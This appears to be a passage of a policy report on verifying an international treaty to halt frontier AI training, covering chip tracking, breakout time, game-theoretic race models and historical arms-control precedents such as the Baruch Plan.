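Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record almost every new chip and follow it to a data centre, and governments could stop production if tracking failed.

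Chips already in use are harder to trace, because companies sold them before anyone kept such a register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had identified the facilities that hold just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. If 1% of those were H100s in a single cluster, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a day or two.

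It is tempting to ignore old chips, since newer ones will soon outnumber them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Its Appendix D plans the search from the largest clusters down:

- **Before the treaty takes effect**, governments find clusters of more than 1,000 H100s at home and gather intelligence on those abroad.
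- **On day 1**, inspectors go to every site with more than 10,000 H100s, while aircraft watch for anyone removing chips.
- **By day 10**, officials have found clusters above 1,000 through server makers' sales records and interviews with construction and maintenance workers. International inspectors visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters.
- **By day 100**, officials have found clusters above 100. Owners of clusters below 1,000 move their chips to secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying large transfers.
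- **By the second year**, officials have found the remaining clusters of more than 16.

Governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips. They would also pay for broken chips, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

The plan should work well for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues expect to register most chips quickly because a few facilities hold most of them, though they base this on a statistical distribution, not a trial. The schedule for smaller clusters seems much too fast. Satellites can recognise big data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The sample of four is tiny, and intelligence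 agencies may do better, but by day 10 the search would still depend mainly on records and people.

Those records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which inspectors most need to trace, because the last buyer on record may never have had the chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it actively tried, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

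A higher limit would make hidden sites much easier to find. Even at 8-bit precision, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so anyone trying to exceed that limit sooner would have to build a site large enough for satellites to see. However, companies could then legally train far more capable models.

### Location checks in 2026

American export controls are the nearest thing to a field trial. Large-scale smuggling already undermines them, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

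One remedy is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The chip signs its answer with a secret key to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and that NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. They rate the method as novel but highly effective. It can't detect chips stored in a warehouse, and a sophisticated operator might interfere with the timing or the servers, so they would combine it with inspections.

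The Chip Security Act, which passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026, would require some check on the location of exported AI chips, either built into the chip or done separately. The chip industry's trade association called the idea untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

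In late 2026, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence legislation. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that officials would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Periodic inspections are a poor choice if owners can predict them.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegation that the group showed inspectors dummy servers in place of machines it had already shipped. They recommend that inspectors check visitors' and hosts' credentials and make sure the equipment works. They also suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48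 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy, which would be hard if the chips were in another country.

These methods would have to change before they could support a treaty. Under export controls, an American agency checks American products, and NVIDIA's system relies on servers that NVIDIA runs. China would have no reason to trust either, and would probably suspect that American tracking software did more than report a location. A treaty would need servers and software that both governments had examined, and a way to include Chinese chips.

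### What inspectors would learn

An inspector who can confirm what a company is training may also learn how to copy it. Location checks reveal little, because they can show roughly where a chip is without showing what it is computing. Checks on training are more sensitive. The most direct method is to repeat part of a declared training run and see whether the results match, but whoever repeats it needs the code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

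Tests of finished models raise the same difficulty, because the owner wants to keep the model's weights secret and the tester wants to keep the test secret. Some chips could protect both, since they can run a program in a sealed mode that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand a well-funded state that tries to break in.

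Checking compliance with restrictions on research would expose the most confidential information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything people type into monitored AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden work. It also considers having inspectors review training runs for new methods, which companies would want to hide from their competitors. The scanning would cover millions of people who have nothing to do with AI research. The paper assumes that governments have already located the vast majority of chips, so this intrusion would be in addition to the search for chips.

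Baker and colleagues recognise that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Their main protection against these risks is to monitor only very large computing projects. That protection disappears if better training methods let small projects become dangerous.

### How a fixed limit weakens

If the computation required for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a run at a fixed limit L will, after t years, match a run today of

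L × r^t.

If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

Evidence from 2026 leaves it very uncertain how fast the required computation is falling. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a much faster fall, by a factor of several each year and possibly ten or more. Epoch cautions that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

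The table applies each rate to the legal limit and to the size of facility that inspectors would have to find:

| Yearly fall in computation | Equivalent today of a 10^24 FLOP run in three years | H100s needed in three years to match 100,000 today | Time until 10,000 H100s can match 100,000 today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 15,000 | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 2.1 years |
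| 10-fold | 10^27 FLOP | 100 | 1 year |

After three years at the fastest rate, the MIRI limit would permit models as capable as those that need 10^27 FLOP today. The last column matters because satellite detection becomes unreliable at around 10,000 H100s. A project too big to hide when states sign a treaty could be small enough to hide one to four years later, even if chips did not improve.

AI progress may be speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which records the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and a lower value means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards,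 about seven times faster.

The required computation isn't necessarily falling seven times faster, because loss also improves when a developer uses more computation, and OpenAI's figures don't separate that effect from the fall in required computation. The acceleration makes a rate above threefold easier to believe, but it doesn't show how far above.

This burst of progress may not last, either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. That is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which notes that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But even a temporary burst would be bad for a treaty that reviewed its threshold only once a year.

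A low limit on training compute might slow the erosion somewhat. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, developers will get less from those improvements and can't test new ideas on larger runs.

A treaty could instead limit loss, and Pachocki suggests that companies could use loss to set shared limits. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because it would apply to the result of training rather than the computation used. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models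 improve*, estimates that when loss is held fixed, freely downloadable reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall. Inspectors would also need access to each model before its later training, and different companies' loss scores are hard to compare. A FLOP limit is cruder, but inspectors can check it without examining the model.

### Breakout time

Verification is mainly a way to catch secret violations. A government could also leave openly, expel the inspectors and begin training. Breakout time is how long it would then need to build what the agreement forbids:

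breakout time = preparation time + training time.

Suppose, only for illustration, that training a superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods and that a country has a million H100s. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, the training would take about 117 days. If methods improved threefold each year, the same training would take about four days after three years. If a ban on research held the improvement to 20% a year, it would take about 68 days. Chip inspections don't slow improvements in methods, which is the best engineering argument for the MIRI draft's unpopular research rules.

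Other governments have to notice the breakout, agree on what it means and act before the training ends. Under the MIRI draft, a government has five days to answer a complaint, so a four-day run could finish before the reply was due. Sanctions would take much longer to have any effect. Preparing for the run might add weeks or months, but a government could do much of that quietly while the treaty was still in force.

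Scher and colleagues list several ways to gain time without destroying the chips. The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's data centres permanently. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country that left would gradually lose the use of its chips. Governments could also put the largest data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

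All three would create new risks. An enemy or a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down AI services that hospitals and banks rely on. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response. Locks inside chips would have to resist engineers with the hardware in their own laboratories and a government's budget.

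## Game theory and laboratory experiments on when states cooperate

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is keeping a treaty, but the government must also prefer the treaty to a race. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a state's own interest would lead it to stay out of a race.

### A game with two states

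Suppose two states each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and restraining themselves. If both restrain, each gets a benefit of 40. If both race, each gets 50, because better AI arrives sooner. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. Racing also risks a catastrophe that costs each state 200, with probability *q* if one state races and *p* if both do. (All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates.)

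A state's expected payoff is its benefit minus 200 times the probability of catastrophe. If *q* is 0.10, for example, a state that races alone expects 80 − 20 = 60.

| One state's expected payoff | *q* = 0.10, *p* = 0.15, prize of 80 | *q* = 0.30, *p* = 0.35, prize of 80 | *q* = 0.30, *p* = 0.35, prize of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It races alone | 60 | 20 | 60 |
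| It restrains alone | −10 | −50 | −50 |
| Both race | 20 | −20 | −20 |

With the lower risks, racing is always the better choice. A state that races gets 60 instead of 40 if the other restrains, and 20 instead of −10 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 20, although both would have got 40 if they had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the other side is complying doesn't help by itself, because a state still does better by cheating.

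With the higher risks and the same prize, a state that expects the other to restrain does best to restrain too, because it gets 40 rather than 20. If it expects the other to race, it should race. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. A state should restrain if it is at least 60% sure that the other will, so verification can secure a deal by giving states that confidence.

If the prize for racing alone rises to 120, the lone racer expects 60 again and the dilemma returns. In general, restraint is the best reply to restraint when

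200 × *q* > prize − 40.

A prize of 80 requires a perceived risk above 20% to deter cheating, and a prize of 120 requires one above 40%. A capability jump can raise both the prize and the perceived risk, so it can make governments more or less inclined to cheat, depending on how much it raises each. If it adds 40 to the prize, the incentive to cheat stays the same only if the perceived risk also rises by 20 percentage points.

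Governments may also disagree about the risk. If one government believes the first column and the other believes the second, the first government will race whatever the other does, and the second will then do better to race as well. If both think *p* is below 5%, they expect a better outcome from a race than from mutual restraint, so they have no reason to want a treaty.

### How rivalry and information affect a race

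*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

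They solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second team, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

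| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every column. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases it. A publicly visible jump in capability could therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on the gap it reveals. With enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is 20% when the leader is 0.8 ahead and 80% when it is only 0.2 ahead.

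This result may not count against the openness that a treaty needs, because the teams in the model have no agreement and choose only once. Seeing a rival's progress is more useful when a state can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its best models for a while can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, though governments have aims beyond the profits that the firms maximise.

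### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Recent advocates of a treaty often reject that assumption. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They start from two beliefs usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI.

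A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simple rule. Suppose that winning safely is worth W, catastrophe costs D, and nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

W ÷ (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability only has to exceed 10%. The conclusion depends heavily on that ratio, though, and leaders may not share the post's view of it. A commenter points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent ageing may see building it quickly as a matter of personal survival.

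Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for unequal states and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Pausing is completely safe in their model, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two equal states compete for a prize that the winner takes entirely, their formulas give three ranges:

- If catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
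- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

These figures assume little doubt that superintelligence is possible. Doubling the model's measure of doubt lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. A capability jump that convinced governments superintelligence was achievable could therefore encourage them to race, even if their view of the danger stayed the same.

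When one state has a large lead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other state races to catch up. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 on the model's scale, the follower won't join a pause unless catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader has less need to take risks, which complicates the usual view that the leading country is harder to persuade.

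Roussel and colleagues make a pause look unusually attractive, because a pause in their model only delays superintelligence. One of the two states still builds it, safely. A halt that might last decades offers a much less certain reward. (Two of the seven authors work for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.)

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, are more cautious. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, they model two equal countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first, but the countries may accelerate anyway. This is compatible with the case for an assurance game, in which mutual racing is also stable. Much of the disagreement is about how large the risks and prizes are, which game theory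 can't settle. Using another RAND model, Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Accumulated risk also matters in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In any single round, two players who both choose unsafe development do better than two who both choose safety. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the maximum risk of losing everything. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones only if *p* exceeds about 13%, but unsafe development remains tempting in every round.

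### How much inspection a deal needs

Even a prisoner's dilemma allows a deal if the victim of cheating can find out in time and respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a state caught cheating early enough faces a renewed race, while one that escapes detection wins. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

(payoff from undetected cheating − payoff from mutual restraint) ÷ (payoff from undetected cheating − payoff from a mutual race).

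In the first column of the two-state game, this is (60 − 40) ÷ (60 − 20), or 50%. In the third column, it is 25%, because the temptation is the same size but the renewed race is much worse for the cheater. Danger therefore helps to hold an agreement together even when the prize is large, provided that the other state would resume racing.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes. But a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, and governments that fear a catastrophe would presumably want a higher chance of detection.

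The required amount of monitoring also rises during a pause. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after two years of compliance a follower that cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and in month 19 the agreement is no longer worth its cost. It would last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, and would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much.

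Gan acknowledges that some of the payoffs are not based on evidence, so these dates are not forecasts. With the costs Gan uses, an agreement works only if catching up would take at least 6.9 months, and Scher and colleagues estimated about six months for China. A halt could last for decades only if it limited the growth of computing power or made inspection steadily cheaper.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. An agreement that relied on verification alone would become unstable if key states thought a sudden withdrawal was plausible, which is an argument for also building limits into the chips.

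### Treaties that enforce themselves

Since nobody can force states to join a treaty or obey it, the economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), concludes that an agreement must be self-enforcing. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013), he describes the usual model, which has three stages:

1. Each country decides whether to join.
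2. The members choose the actions that are best for them as a group.
3. Each non-member does what is best for itself.

A treaty is self-enforcing if no country wants to join or leave, the members don't want to rewrite their obligations, and the non-members don't want to change what they are doing.

Barrett illustrates this with six countries that have €40 each. Unless they contribute €120 in total, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever it has left. A treaty asks each country for €20. If one country leaves, the other five do best to contribute €84 in total and let it supply the missing €36. It will contribute that much, because keeping €4 for certain is as good as a 10% chance of keeping €40. But it would keep €20 by staying in the treaty, so no country leaves.

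In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because only severe punishments would then deter countries from staying out. Such punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to use them aren't credible. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer solved this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had their own reason to impose the restrictions, since production would otherwise have moved abroad.

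AI is more favorable to cooperation than climate change in one respect, the small number of leading states. Two states can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, even if they are free to renegotiate, but Barrett finds that this may fail with three or more. The United States and China currently matter far more than any other state, though cheaper training could add rivals. A threat to deny chips to a small non-member also looks credible, because carrying it out would protect the members' own lead, but a threat of trade sanctions against the United States or China does not.

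Barrett criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for concentrating on emission targets before asking what they could enforce. By that standard, setting the exact FLOP ceiling in an AI treaty is less urgent than working out what would keep the two leading powers in the treaty.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Barrett's theory also predicts that countries will cooperate more easily if they know exactly where the danger begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of ten and were not told that the game was about climate change.

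Each student had €11, enough to buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20 so that nobody would go home in debt. With a threshold of 150, members earned €12.50 each if they all bought 15 chips and lost €4 each if nobody bought any. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then chose privately how many chips to buy.

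Ten groups played each version:

| What players knew | Average number of chips | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 but gave its buyer only €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and a €0.05 return. The ten players together gained €2 from the chip, so each wanted it bought but preferred that someone else pay.

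Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail if the range was wider than 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
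| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably describe the same groups, so they are not independent confirmation.)

The same mechanism probably applies to AI, because nobody knows how much computation or what ability would make a system uncontrollable, so each government can tell itself that one more training run adds little risk. The players' non-binding announcements also resemble leaders' declarations. About a third of the players facing an uncertain threshold proposed that their group buy 200 chips, the only safe total, but the groups bought fewer than 80 on average. An agreed ceiling for AI would be equally weak without penalties, because crossing it wouldn't by itself cause a disaster.

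A warning shot might help by showing more precisely where the danger lies, but the experiments suggest that a small reduction in uncertainty can have no effect. The reduction needed depends on the stakes. The theory predicts that if the loss had been €95 instead of €15, players could have cooperated even when the threshold lay anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that regards human extinction as a real possibility might accept strict limits even if it is very uncertain about the threshold.

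The experiments differ from an AI race between states in other ways. The students were equal and anonymous, played for small sums, and had no inspectors or means of punishing anyone. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades might cooperate more. But a state that races alone might gain power over the others, while a student who bought no chips only saved a few euros. A single AI developer could also cause a catastrophe on its own.

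### What a prepared draft can do after a shock

These models and experiments explain little about when a government will consider a treaty at all. Two theories from political science address that question.

John Kingdon developed the idea of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing American officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport. He describes three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A window opens when the three come together, and usually closes soon. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs spend years preparing a proposal and then attach it to whatever problem has the government's attention.

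In Kingdon's theory, a draft treaty belongs to the stream of proposals. The theory predicts that an existing draft will have a large advantage after a shock, because officials will have little time to write one and will prefer a text that looks workable and familiar. But a shock mainly changes the stream of problems, so if the president or the ruling party remains hostile, the draft will probably go unused. An election could open a window for adoption without any shock. The theory also suggests that governments might adopt a draft that doesn't fit the problem, such as a ban on superintelligence after a cyberattack by much weaker AI.

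In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which he defined as sudden, fairly rare shocks that do harm or suggest greater harm is coming, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Groups that want change use these events to gain attention, while defenders of existing policy try to limit their effect. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped end a deadlock of more than a decade over oil-spill liability, and Congress passed a law the next year.

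Birkland's theory therefore predicts that a draft treaty will help most if an organised group is ready to promote it and explain the event. The theory also gives more weight to the kind of shock. An incident with identifiable victims should improve a treaty's chances more than a jump in AI capabilities that has hurt nobody, unless the jump makes a future disaster easy to imagine.

Both theories come from American domestic politics, and both explain why issues get attention better than why policies are adopted. A treaty needs the United States and China to be receptive at the same time. If each were receptive 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would be receptive only 1% of the time. A shock that alarmed both could improve those odds considerably. But it would also help anyone with a ready plan for a national crash programme, and officials who recognised the larger gains from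 AI before the larger dangers might choose that plan.

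## What preceded earlier treaties and agencies for dangerous technologies

After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme that produced a Soviet bomb in four years. American officials drafted a scheme to put atomic energy under international control, but it failed, and governments took eleven years to agree on a much weaker agency.

Advocates of an AI treaty more often point to quicker cases. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that a grave threat can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Some agreements did follow a shock within months, but those that dealt with inspection were among the slowest:

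| Shock | Agreement | Signed, opened for signature or adopted | Interval | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Baruch Plan, presented 14 June 1946 | Never | – | Never |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | IAEA Statute | 26 October 1956 | 11 years 3 months | 29 July 1957 |
| End of the Cuban Missile Crisis, 28 October 1962 | Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | 20 June 1963 |
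| End of the Cuban Missile Crisis, 28 October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 9 months | 10 October 1963 |
| No single shock | Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | – | 26 March 1975 |
| Report of the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | 1 January 1989 |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions | 26 September 1986 | 5 months | 27 October 1986 and 26 February 1987 |
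| Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, mid-1991 | IAEA's model Additional Protocol | 15 May 1997 | About 6 years | Separately for each state |
| Covid-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Not yet |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic energy. Soviet spies had already infiltrated the bomb project, but the two leaders chose to keep it secret and agreed to have Bohr watched.

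In March 1946 the State Department published a plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which drew heavily on the ideas of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer and the other advisers doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants belonging to rival governments. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any government that mined uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to judge its intentions. MIRI's draft treats unauthorised training runs in the same way. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and would still have plants of their own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation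 rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman sent Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had made the plan harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, which permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the State Department committee, thought the punishment clause would only drive the Soviet Union away, since punishing a great power would mean war anyway.

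Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing bombs within three months. They would work out controls afterwards and keep their vetoes.

Both governments had good reasons to refuse the order of steps the other proposed. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreign inspectors its uranium and factories, in effect giving a list of targets to the only country with atomic bombs. It also expected to be outvoted in an authority full of American allies. The Americans would still know how to make bombs after scrapping the ones they had. A 2026 post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the offer as "a pinky promise" in return for intrusive inspections.

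The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, but it saw them as a counterweight to a much larger Soviet army in Europe. If it destroyed them first, it would have to trust a closed police state not to hide a weapons programme. Canada had just exposed a Soviet spy ring seeking atomic secrets. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up, so delay seemed to carry little risk. In July, during the talks, the American military exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

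The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days earlier. Diplomats went on arguing until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and manoeuvring in domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, put more weight on Soviet fears that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Stalin ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, before the plan was proposed, so the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* gets the order slightly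 wrong when it opens by saying that the attempt failed and "the nuclear arms race ensued". A gentler American plan would probably have failed too, though Stalin would have found it more awkward to refuse.

The same dispute over what comes first could arise with AI. The leading country will want inspections to work before it gives anything up, and the country behind will want the lead removed first. MIRI's proposed halt avoids part of this problem, because both sides would stop large training runs together. But existing models would keep running, so China could fairly complain that the agreement preserved whatever lead American companies had when it began. Forethought's proposed project, which the United States would dominate, is much closer to what Gromyko rejected.

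### The slow path to the IAEA

The IAEA grew out of a less ambitious proposal, which President Eisenhower made in December 1953. He proposed that governments hand over some nuclear material to an agency that would help countries use it for electricity and medicine. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons by then, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. The Soviet government was dismissive at first but joined the negotiations in 1955.

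The statute they agreed on gave the agency inspectors but didn't require members to open their own programmes to inspection. General inspections of countries without nuclear weapons began only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, nearly 25 years after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

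The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the NPT could assign inspections to an existing agency, while an AI treaty would have to create one. This is a good argument for governments to start with an AI body that does something modest, such as sharing safety research, because it would at least have a staff and a budget when they wanted it to inspect data centres.

### Three quick agreements

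#### The Cuban Missile Crisis

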